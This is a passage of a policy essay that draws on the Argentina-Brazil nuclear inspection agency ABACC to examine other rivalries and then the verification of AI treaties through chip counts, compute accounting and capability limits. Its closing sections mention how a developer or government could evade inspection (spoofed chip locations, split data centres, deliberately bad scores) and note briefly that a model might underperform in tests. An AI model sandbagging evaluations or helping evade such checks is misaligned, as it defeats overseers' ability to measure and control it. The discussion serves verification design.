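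Collor might have behaved like Menem even if Brazil had still been behind Argentina in 1990, because he was already dismantling the military's programme and wanted credit for it abroad. Parity therefore seems to have been an answer to one strong objection, from officials who still wanted to compete, rather than a condition that Brazil had to meet. It mattered most under Sarney, who could not overrule those officials.

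### Did ABACC end the competition?

Most of the evidence of trust between Argentina and Brazil is older than ABACC, though Dunlap credits the agency with creating the trust they needed to establish themselves firmly as states without nuclear weapons. By 1984, according to Spektor, Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war. In 1988 Brazil's new constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and the two countries signed a treaty on economic integration that every party in Argentina's Congress supported. Collor renounced peaceful nuclear explosions at the United Nations ten months before the two countries signed the agreement that founded ABACC.

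An article in Nuclear Engineering International makes the bolder claim that the agreements beginning with ABACC brought a tenfold increase in economic cooperation. The order of events also counts against this claim. Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay signed the treaty creating the Mercosur common market in March 1991, four months before the Guadalajara agreement, and the first integration protocols date from 1986. Lower tariffs are a more likely cause of the increase in trade than uranium accounting. ABACC and Mercosur both seem to have resulted from the same change in relations.

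The nuclear competition had been over technology and prestige, and by 1990 what was left of it had mostly run out of money, which neither president wanted to keep spending on it. ABACC formalised the end of that competition more than it caused it. Brazil's military was an exception, because it still had plans on paper for a weapons programme when Collor took office. Collor was already acting against those plans, but the Common System obliged his successors to account for the uranium that any such programme would need.

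Without ABACC, both programmes would still have been short of money in the 1990s, and Argentina would probably still have joined the NPT under Menem, which would have brought in the IAEA. Whether Brazil would have accepted IAEA inspection is less certain. Carasales describes an active lobby there against both the Quadripartite Agreement and the Treaty of Tlatelolco, and Brazil took much longer than Argentina to approve them. An agreement that treated Brazil as an equal partner and came with an agency in Rio was easier to defend in Congress than an agreement with the IAEA alone. Without that option, Brazil might have stayed outside comprehensive safeguards for several more years. This would have mattered more to its suppliers and other neighbours than to Argentina, whose engineers already had a good idea of what Brazil was doing.

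The difference would have grown after 2000, when Brazil began investing in nuclear technology again. Lula criticised the NPT to a military audience during his 2002 campaign. His first science minister said publicly that Brazil should learn how to build nuclear devices, and lost his job. His vice-president, José Alencar, later said that a nuclear deterrent had great value for a country with long borders and offshore oil. The government disowned these remarks, but in the same years it opened the plant at Resende and revived the submarine. Spektor writes that Argentina began to worry that Brazil's intentions might be changing.

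Argentina responded by seeking more joint projects, and signed new nuclear agreements with Brazil in 2008, 2010 and 2011. Many things encouraged this calm response, including Mercosur, the IAEA's inspections and Brazil's repeated funding shortages. But Argentina also had inspectors who had been inside Resende. Without them, it would have had to rely on the IAEA's summaries. Some Argentines oppose the Additional Protocol because they fear it would end their only chance to "peep into" the Brazilian programme, which suggests they think the programme is still worth watching.

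Spektor concludes from this that the arrangement has managed the two countries' suspicions without removing them. An American diplomatic cable from December 2009, published by WikiLeaks, shows that Argentine officials had considered what to do if Brazil left ABACC or developed the capacity to make nuclear weapons, though they thought it unlikely. Argentina would not build a bomb but would display its ability with an advanced peaceful project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker. This would show Brazil that Argentina was not far behind, though it would not protect Argentina from a Brazilian bomb. Both countries had built their enrichment plants for roughly the same purpose.

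## Why has no other pair of nuclear rivals copied ABACC?

Argentina could consider responding to a Brazilian bomb with an icebreaker because it did not expect Brazil to drop the bomb on Buenos Aires. Few other nuclear rivals have so little fear of attack from each other, and no other pair has set up an agency like ABACC.

Orpet Peixoto and Sonia Fernández, the two ABACC directors whom Dunlap interviewed in 2014, said the agency had been possible because Argentina and Brazil had aligned their technical systems, built political and military confidence, and been willing to accept strict inspection. Peixoto thought parts of the system could work elsewhere, even in the Middle East. Fernández was doubtful, because in South America trust had grown among engineers before it reached the politicians.

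Her history is slightly oversimplified, since contact between the engineers led to little until the two governments had settled the dam dispute. VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, from a German research project, describes trust growing from the top down and the bottom up at the same time, which fits the record better.

The directors' conditions are easier to test on other countries if they are made more concrete. Technical alignment is difficult unless two countries have similar nuclear status and have declared what they own. Confidence grows more easily when the rivalry is mild. A government will accept inspectors only if somebody powerful at home wants them.

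| Rivals | Equal status | Declared programmes | Mild rivalry | Backing at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil, 1990 | Yes, both could enrich and neither had weapons | Largely | Yes | Both presidents |
| North and South Korea, 1992 | No | Disputed | No | Only in the South |
| India and Pakistan, 2026 | Yes, both have weapons | Lists of sites only | No | No sign of it |
| Israel and Iran, 2026 | No | Not by Israel | No | No sign of it |
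| Iran and its Gulf neighbours, 2026 | No | Partly | No | Untested |

### The two Koreas

The Koreas came closest to copying ABACC, and tried within months of its founding. In 1991 the United States still kept nuclear weapons on bases in South Korea, and the South suspected the North of building a large reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre. President George H. W. Bush announced cuts to American tactical nuclear weapons that September, and on 18 December South Korea's president, Roh Tae-woo, declared that none remained in his country.

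North Korea had been demanding a treaty that would also keep out American ships and aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons. On 26 December it dropped this demand and offered a draft that copied most of the South's. In *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective*, a paper from the mid-1990s, the South Korean arms-control researcher Seongwhun Cheon suggests that the North changed its position because it needed better relations with Washington and Tokyo to escape its economic troubles.

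Five days later the two sides agreed on a Joint Declaration, which came into force in February 1992. They gave up nuclear weapons and also enrichment and reprocessing plants, which Argentina and Brazil had kept. To check compliance, each would inspect sites "chosen by the other side and agreed to by the two sides". A Joint Nuclear Control Commission was to work out the details.

When the commission first met, in March 1992, the South proposed that each side could visit up to 56 places a year. Together, the two countries could then have made roughly as many visits as ABACC does. Up to twelve times a year, a side could choose a place to visit on 24 hours' notice, and the other could not refuse. Cheon counts 20 military bases among the 56 places. *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization*, a chronology from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, instead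 describes a proposal at the next meeting for 16 inspections of nuclear sites and 40 of military bases. In both accounts, the South was asking for much more than nuclear inspection.

North Korea offered to open only Yongbyon, and in return it wanted to inspect every American base in South Korea at the same time. South Korea answered that its own nuclear plants had been open to the IAEA since 1975, so the two sides should exchange access to plants for access to plants, and access to bases for access to bases.

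The North also objected that inspections without a right of refusal would break the declaration. It was right about the wording, which let each government veto inspections of the places the other most wanted to see. Argentina and Brazil avoided this kind of haggling by putting all their nuclear material under the same rules and excluding military bases.

The talks then became linked to Team Spirit, the yearly exercise of American and South Korean forces, which the South had cancelled for 1992 as a gesture. When the commission made no progress, the South said it would hold the 1993 exercise unless the North allowed at least one inspection, and the North refused to negotiate until the South cancelled the exercise. The commission met for the thirteenth and last time in January 1993. In March the North announced that it would leave the NPT. According to NTI, the two countries never carried out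 an inspection under the declaration.

Cheon blames the lack of trust, the North's secrecy, and the fact that neither Korea had a good way to watch the other without inspectors. The last of these can't have been decisive, because Argentina and Brazil had no spy satellites either, and made do with an embassy official's study of power lines and a few detours by military aircraft.

In *Applying ABACC Experiences to the Korean Peninsula*, the record of a workshop held about ten years after ABACC's founding, Cheon puts more weight on the order of events and calls it a mistake to have agreed on inspections before building any confidence. The South American case supports him. Argentina settled for a working group at Foz do Iguaçu in 1985, and inspections came only after five more years of visits and meetings. South Korea asked for trial inspections within weeks of the declaration taking effect,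 and told the North that there would be no economic exchange without a nuclear accord.

But Argentina had time to wait, because no plant in Brazil was about to produce enough material for a bomb. In early 1992 a senior South Korean diplomat said North Korea would be able to make weapons-grade plutonium by June. After five years of visits, the North might have had a weapon. Another workshop participant suggested saving time by building confidence while preparing for inspections, which already involves exchanging lists of plants and stocks and making preliminary visits.

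The North may also never have been mainly interested in a bargain with the South. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* suggests that from 1990 or 1991 it was trying to trade its weapons programme for security and economic ties with the United States. That would explain its fixation on American bases, and why in 1994 it made a deal on its reactors with Washington after two years of refusing Seoul. This explanation fits less well with the secret enrichment programme that, according to NTI, the North admitted to in 2002. Either way, Seoul needed American consent to grant what the North was asking for, whereas Argentina and Brazil could settle everything between themselves.

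The gap between the Koreas has since widened, because the North now has nuclear weapons. The North's vice foreign minister, Kim Son-gyong, told the United Nations on 28 September 2026 that its nuclear status was "permanently fixed" (*Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, The Korea Times, 2026). South Korea had already stopped putting disarmament first, but experts doubt that this will bring the North back to talks (Gong, *South Korea ditches 'denuclearization-first' strategy. What will Pyongyang do next?*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2021) expects any progress to start with caps on parts of the North's programme, and calls thorough on-site inspection "anathema" to Pyongyang. The Koreas do not have equal status, their rivalry is not mild, and nobody with power in the North is known to want inspectors.

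### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are more evenly matched. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that India had about 190 nuclear weapons and Pakistan 170 in January 2026, according to The Pioneer's *India deployed nuclear warheads, claims SIPRI* (2026). On 31 December 1988, eight months after Alfonsín toured Aramar, the two countries also agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites. They have exchanged lists of the sites covered every 1 January since 1992, and the 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

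*Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, a University of Maryland study, finds that both countries have kept the promise in peace and in conflict. General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said in August 2026 that an Indian munition searching for radars may have accidentally landed on Kirana Hills, a Pakistani nuclear facility, during the countries' four-day war in May 2025 (The Week, *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?*, 2026). An accident would not break the agreement, which forbids actions "aimed at" destroying such sites (NTI, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, 1988), but Pakistan has only India's word that it was an accident.

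The two countries have never gone further than exchanging lists of nuclear sites. Neither can visit a site on the other's list or check that the list is complete.

Dunlap wonders whether something like ABACC might, surprisingly, suit two nuclear-armed rivals, and arithmetic gives the idea some support. ABACC's inspectors have to notice if a single bomb's worth of material goes missing, because it could become a country's first bomb. One more weapon would add less than 1 per cent to either the Indian or the Pakistani arsenal, so inspectors there could tolerate larger errors and longer gaps between visits. But neither government would let its rival count its existing weapons, so inspectors could check only that enrichment and reprocessing plants were making no more material for weapons.

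Even this would meet strong resistance. Pakistan has long opposed talks on a worldwide ban of that kind because India would keep the larger stock, much as Brazil feared in 1985 that inspection would freeze Argentina's lead. India also has to think about China, which would not be bound by a deal with Pakistan. Inspectors could also learn where a country keeps its weapons material, and its rival would then know where to strike. Argentina and Brazil did not have this fear, since neither had a nuclear arsenal.

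India and Pakistan therefore have neither a mild rivalry nor visible support at home for letting the other side's inspectors in. Even their more modest agreements are under strain. In September 2026 India protested after a Pakistani warship collided with an Indian one, and said the Pakistani ship had breached a 1991 agreement between the two countries on military conduct, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026).

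### The Middle East

John Carlson, who used to run Australia's nuclear safeguards office, has worked out in some detail how ABACC's methods might apply in the Middle East. In *Nuclear Verification in a Middle East WMD Free Zone* (2021), a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, he imagines a zone without nuclear weapons covering the 22 members of the Arab League, Iran and Israel. The IAEA would keep its role, and a regional inspectorate would work beside it. Where possible, inspectors would go to the countries that most worried their own governments.

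Carlson also considered Euratom as a model, but Euratom replaces national nuclear authorities, and he thinks the region is not integrated enough for that. He would still give inspectors Euratom's wide right of access. He would also leave decisions on safeguards violations to the IAEA, which would avoid the two-against-two deadlock possible in ABACC's Commission.

Exchanging inspectors is simple for two countries. Twenty-four countries form 276 pairs, many of which have no diplomatic relations. Only a few of the countries have plants that need much inspecting, so most could offer little in return for access to another country's plants.

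Israel's defence ministry and atomic energy commission had studied ABACC closely, according to a participant in the Korean workshop who had helped to run similar meetings in the Middle East. The Israelis did not expect to trust an IAEA finding that Iran was free of nuclear weapons unless their own people had taken part in the inspections. ABACC can give Argentina and Brazil this kind of assurance only because each admits the other's inspectors. Israel would likewise have to admit Iranian inspectors, but it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons and is the only state in Carlson's zone outside the NPT.

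If a nuclear-armed country agreed to give up its weapons, inspectors would have little experience to draw on. South Africa is the only country where international inspectors have verified nuclear disarmament, and it had dismantled its weapons before they arrived.

Iran and its Arab neighbours across the Gulf are a better match in that all of them are in the NPT and none has nuclear weapons. But Iran has enriched uranium to 60 per cent, while the United Arab Emirates has promised the United States not to enrich at all. The calculation that explained Brazil's reluctance in 1985 gives a much longer head start here. Suppose that Iran needed six months to make enough material for a bomb, that a neighbour starting from nothing needed ten years, and that inspectors caught a violation after one month. Iran would have its material 1 + 120 − 6 = 115 months before the neighbour did. Instant detection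 would shorten that lead by only one month.

A warning would still be valuable if an ally such as the United States acted on it, but the neighbour would then depend on that ally. It might prefer the ally's intelligence to inspections that also opened its own sites to Iran. Carlson considers nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly, the hardest problem for the zone because inspections may not give enough warning. He therefore wants the region to consider limits on enrichment and reprocessing. Argentina and Brazil did without such limits.

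Recent events have made such a bargain harder. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and Iran then restricted its cooperation with the IAEA. In November 2026 the IAEA's director praised the inspection terms of Saudi Arabia's planned nuclear deal with the United States, but the deal gives no role to Iran or any other neighbour.

### Why similar countries have less need of it

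Other pairs of countries may have a mild rivalry and comparable nuclear industries, but most of them already have IAEA inspectors in their plants. Argentina and Brazil wanted their own agency partly because they meant to stay outside the NPT. For two countries already under comprehensive safeguards, a joint agency would cost money and expose each country's industry to a competitor. Nuclear-weapon-free zones are an easier option for governments that want a regional commitment. Dunlap counts 114 countries in such zones and two in ABACC.

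One argument for a second agency is the IAEA's workload. Peixoto and Fernández expected it to have "too much to do" within about thirty years. Cheon adds that inspectors who share a language and culture with the people they inspect may notice things that outsiders miss. So far, though, other countries have drawn on ABACC's technical work without copying the institution. South Korea's nuclear control institute signed a cooperation agreement with ABACC in 2006 that covers information exchanges and short visits and renews automatically every two years.

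### Did it work only because the case was easy?

At the Korean workshop, a political scientist asked whether Brazil or Argentina had ever felt threatened by war or by "state extinction", as the Koreas had. If not, ABACC succeeded where it was least needed and is a poor guide for rivals who fear each other.

Dunlap replies that during the dam dispute of the 1970s, politicians, diplomats and nuclear experts in both countries would have thought the prospects of such an agency "illusory at best". They looked little better in 1985, when Brazil turned down mutual guarantees, and in 1989, when most of the outsiders at the Montevideo meeting still doubted that the cooperation was sincere.

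People expected failure, but that doesn't show that the case was hard. Outsiders had long assumed that Argentina was building a bomb, and they seem to have been wrong. They may be misjudging other rivalries now, which is a reason not to rule out a pair of countries merely because it looks hostile from a distance. This argument does not help much with the two Koreas or with India and Pakistan, because both pairs have fought wars.

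The objection is right that the danger of war was low, but getting the two governments to agree was harder than it implies. Agreement took five years from Argentina's proposal, even though neither government wanted to fight the other. Rivals who have no plans to build a weapon, but cannot convince each other or their own officials to allow inspections, face much the same difficulty.

The judgement that inspections were "least needed" also applies only to 1991. When Argentina began to worry about Brazil's intentions again after 2000, it already had inspectors with access to Brazil's plants. Getting that access then would have been much harder, because a government under suspicion has more reason to refuse.

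## What would AI rivals count and inspect in place of uranium?

ABACC's inspectors count uranium and plutonium because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one or the other, and because a kilogram taken from a store leaves it a kilogram short. Two governments that wanted to check each other's work on artificial intelligence (AI) would need something comparable to count. Computer chips come closest, but a government could use its chips for forbidden work without moving them, so counting them would not reveal the violation.

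The AI systems that worry governments most are large models, programs that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on their own. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers use thousands of specialised chips in a data centre to process an enormous quantity of text and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training software rewards good answers. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also requires chips.

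The finished product of AI training is a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and copying it leaves the original in place. ABACC's basic check subtracts the material a plant has from what it should have, so the same check on weights would not detect a copy. Training methods are no easier to count, since much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads.

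*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, builds its proposals around chips because they are physical objects and easier to control than data or algorithms. If chips take the place of uranium, most parts of the Common System have some counterpart.

| What ABACC does | Nearest counterpart for AI | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Collects a description of each plant | Description of each data centre's chips, cabling and power supply | Only an agreement |
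| Keeps accounts of uranium | Register of chips and a log of the work they do | An agreement, and a trustworthy way to log the work |
| Counts and measures containers | Counting chips and testing a random few | Access to the buildings |
| Uses seals and cameras | Cameras, sealed racks, chips that report their location | Better tamper-proofing for the chips |
| Sends samples to a laboratory | Repeating random pieces of the logged work | A data centre that both sides trust |
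| Wipes surfaces for traces of secret enrichment | Power and network measurements, interviews with staff | Methods that still work against a determined cheat |

### How many missing chips would matter?

For chips there can be no fixed equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that counts as a significant quantity, because a small number of chips can do the same work as a large number if they have longer:

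Time for a forbidden run = operations needed ÷ (diverted chips × speed × utilisation)

Suppose two countries forbid any training run of more than 10^27 operations (single additions or multiplications). That is about twice the 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates for the training of Grok 4, the largest run for which it gives a figure. If each diverted chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 289 days and 10,000 in about eight years. An inspector who came once a year would find the smaller group missing long before it finished, but the larger group could finish between two visits.

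Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which data centres began installing in large numbers in 2025, are faster, performing about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. A forbidden run would take 116 days on 100,000 of them and a little over three years on 10,000. Rearranging the formula gives the number of Blackwell chips that could finish such a run between two visits, if inspectors came at the intervals the IAEA uses for nuclear material.

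| Limit on a training run | Visits every month | Visits every three months | Visits every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 390,000 chips | 130,000 chips | 32,000 chips |
| 10^26 operations | 39,000 chips | 13,000 chips | 3,200 chips |
| 10^25 operations | 3,900 chips | 1,300 chips | 320 chips |

Inspectors would easily notice the loss of 130,000 chips, but a limit of 10^27 training operations is probably far too high. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were ahead of everyone else's. He warned that a threshold of 10^26 would miss capable models and said Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had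 left an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

The disclosure matters to anyone hoping to base a treaty on chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that chips outside any monitored data centre might soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they weren't already. Another commenter pointed out that McCandlish had spoken only of most models, so the strongest may have used more. That is a fair correction, but the main problem remains because the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling.

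*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined about 40 tests of AI models into one scale of capability, then separated the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. It estimated that developers needed roughly six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The number of chips that could train it in three months would fall from 13,000 to about 2,200, and then to about 360. The 8 kg figure for plutonium dates from 1977 and has not had to change, because even with better engineering a bomb still needs several kilograms of metal. A fixed limit in an AI agreement would restrain less every year, so the two governments would have to keep agreeing to lower it.

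### Finding the chips

Counting chips requires no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leaves. The *Summary* of their work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs both researchers, adds that countries could begin almost immediately. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone, so it has a reason to want inspections to be possible, but this part of its case is uncontroversial.

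Inspectors would not need to test every chip. The formula ABACC uses to decide how many uranium containers to open works for chips too. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the operator has replaced 1,300 of them with dummies. The removed chips would be enough to finish a run of 10^25 operations in three months. Inspectors who tested about 230 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. If the limit were 10^26 operations, the operator would need to remove 13,000 chips, and two dozen tests would be enough. The imaginary fuel plant needed 91 checks because a thief had to empty only five containers.

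Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. Inspectors in 1994 had to trust that Argentina and Brazil had listed all their old uranium, and AI inspectors would also start from a declared stock that might be incomplete. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers took $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At roughly $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips. If they were all Blackwells and one operator had them, that operator could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

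A secret data centre would at least be easier to notice than a secret enrichment plant. Ten thousand Blackwell chips, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 20 megawatts, more than six hundred times as much as the thousand hidden centrifuges imagined earlier. But an operator could divide the chips among twenty buildings that each use about one megawatt and train a single model across all of them. This is already possible to some extent, and Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that it will soon reduce efficiency only slightly. Scher and Thiergart conclude that following chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for data centres. Few factories can make the chips, and the buyers are also concentrated. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's new compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026),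 in *The Epoch Brief*.

Chips could also report where they are. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within a five-millisecond round trip is at most about 500 km away. A cheat could delay the answer but not speed it up. The weak point is the secret key stored inside the chip to prove its identity. A government that extracted the key could have another computer answer from the declared place while the chip worked elsewhere. Today's chips are not secure enough to stop a well-resourced state from doing this, according to MIRI.

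### Watching what the chips do

An operator can use declared chips for a forbidden run without removing any of them. At the next visit, inspectors will find every chip in its rack and have no way to tell from the chips what they computed last month. Inspectors therefore have to account for the chips' work as well as the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what the chips did and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation.

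Accounting for computation runs into the same difficulty as nuclear accounting. A data centre with 100,000 Blackwell chips performs about 3 × 10^27 operations a year at 40 per cent utilisation. Suppose inspectors could account for that work with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the accuracy the IAEA expects at a plutonium reprocessing plant. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody has run such a system. With the same odds used for the fuel plants, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 95 per cent chance of detection, the smallest diversion inspectors could reliably detect would be about 10^26 operations. Accounting alone would therefore be just accurate enough to enforce a limit of 10^26, but inspectors could not reliably detect a run of 10^25. At a data centre ten times larger, they could not reliably detect a run of either size.

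So inspectors need the equivalent of a laboratory sample, and they need it without seeing the model, which is likely to be among the operator's most valuable secrets. One way to do this is to repeat part of the work:

1. The operator divides the year's work into short stretches and saves the state of the chips' memory at the start and end of each. For each stretch it gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of the code, the data and the saved states. A fingerprint discloses nothing about its contents, but the operator cannot later swap them for something else without changing it.
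2. Inspectors choose some stretches at random.
3. The operator sends the material for those stretches, encrypted, to a data centre that both countries have checked and trust.
4. Computers there repeat the work from the saved starting point, compare the result with the saved end point, and tell the inspectors only whether they match.

If the operator divided a year's work by the 100,000 chips into 10,000 equal stretches, a forbidden run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 317 of them. Inspectors would need to repeat 95 stretches to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one of those, which would keep about 950 chips in the trusted data centre busy all year. A run of 10^25 would occupy 32 stretches, and inspectors would have to repeat nearly 900 for the same chance. The repeated results wouldn't match the originals exactly, because chips round their sums slightly differently from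 run to run, so the checking computers would have to allow small differences while still rejecting faked results.

Brazil's centrifuges show that inspectors can verify a process they aren't allowed to watch by measuring what goes in and what comes out. Inspectors can weigh uranium hexafluoride, but checking AI this way would require each government to send its most valuable software to a building that its rival had helped to equip. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Harack and colleagues think it achievable within a few years of serious effort, if governments also install dedicated verification hardware in data centres. They judged that countries could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, but not yet rules about what data centres compute. Their optimism deserves some weight because they assumed that software would improve quickly and that governments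 would use AI for secret military work, both of which make inspection harder.

Limiting the connections between chips would be simpler, and inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. To train one model together, groups of chips must constantly exchange corrections to its weights, whereas answering users' questions requires sending only text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, leave the fast links inside each group alone, and restrict each group to 10 megabits a second with the outside. If a group produced 100,000 word fragments a second at about four bytes each, its text would take up about a third of the link. Sending one full set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights would take more than nine days, and training needs a great many sets. One group working alone would need two and a half years to complete 10^25 operations. Compression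 could shrink the corrections a good deal, so the limit would have to account for it.

Other methods are less mature. A training run may have a characteristic pattern of power use, but an operator who knows what inspectors are looking for can disguise it. A secure processor attached to each chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone opens it, could record the chip's work or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but warned that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. In the meantime, staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers could expose a secret run.

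Some of this has begun voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and how much of its research AI performs. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators would come by invitation, so the arrangement is closer to Sarney's visit to Pilcaniyeu than to ABACC. But Argentina and Brazil also spent years on visits before they accepted inspectors.

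### What should the limit be measured in?

Inspectors can count operations, but operations are a poor measure of what a model can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki 2026). If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better for both.

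Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, which companies normally guard, and suggested that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued similarly on 30 November for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it reflects better software as well as more chips, while a count of operations misses the software improvements.

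Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it measures only pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) sets out the figures he used, which are mostly OpenAI's. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

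Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Kaplan also worries that if an agreement capped only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be harder to do safely. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an idea of how much a cap would achieve. It compares 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, models still improved by 6.9 points a year on Epoch's scale, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held under an agreement, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, since companies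 that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else. Halving the speed would still be a considerable achievement for an arms-control agreement, so Kaplan's objection weakens the proposal but doesn't defeat it.

A more practical weakness for inspectors is that companies' perplexity scores aren't directly comparable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that companies test their models on different texts and divide words into fragments differently. Ivanov got round this by testing every model on the same text, written after developers had finished training the models, and adjusting for the different fragments. Inspectors could do the same if companies let them run the unfinished model, but they would have to be sure it was the right one. A dishonest developer could also make a good model score badly. Ivanov's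 example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It might be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a score for the finished model's capability, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check all three. These measures are closer to what governments fear than operations or perplexity, but they are also the hardest to inspect. A model might perform below its ability in a test, and MIRI notes that capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them. Rival governments would probably have to settle for counting operations to find out which models deserve attention, then testing those models directly.

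### A stock that triples in months

The uranium that ABACC monitors tripled over the agency's first thirty years, growing by a little under 4 per cent a year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate it triples in eleven months and would grow nearly four-hundredfold in five years.

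Even that understates what the chips can do. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6 times. A register that recorded only each chip's operations per second would miss much of this growth.

Chips need checking for as long as they run, whereas uranium in a sealed container needs little further attention. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run, inspectors must repeat a number of stretches of computing equal to about three times the total work divided by the limit. If a country's compute grew 3.3 times a year, and the two governments cut the limit sixfold each year to keep pace with better software, the number of checks needed would grow about twentyfold each year. Shorter stretches would take less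 effort to check, but the operator would have to save many more states. No agency could hire inspectors fast enough to keep up, so computers would have to do most of the checking. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might eventually examine a rival's secrets and report only its verdict, though governments would first need a way to establish that it was trustworthy.

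### Abilities that spread without chips

Even perfect accounting would miss a country that got its AI from somebody else's training run. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The developer can collect those answers as an ordinary customer by sending the stronger model many questions.

Training a model on another model's answers takes too little computation to exceed any plausible limit. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each word fragment. Training a model with 100 billion weights on a million answers of 10,000 fragments each would therefore take about 6 × 10^21 operations. That is less than a thousandth of the 10^25 limit that Anthropic prefers, and 1,000 Blackwell chips could do it in under two hours. The developer still needs a reasonably good model to start from, and copying answers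 does not normally produce a model better than the one that gave them. But a country that only wanted to keep up could avoid much of the computation that inspectors were looking for. The best defence is for companies that sell access to their models to look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions. An agreement could require this, and inspectors could check that the companies did it.

The starting model may cost nothing, because several developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, which anyone can download, run privately and train further. These models can do harm. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

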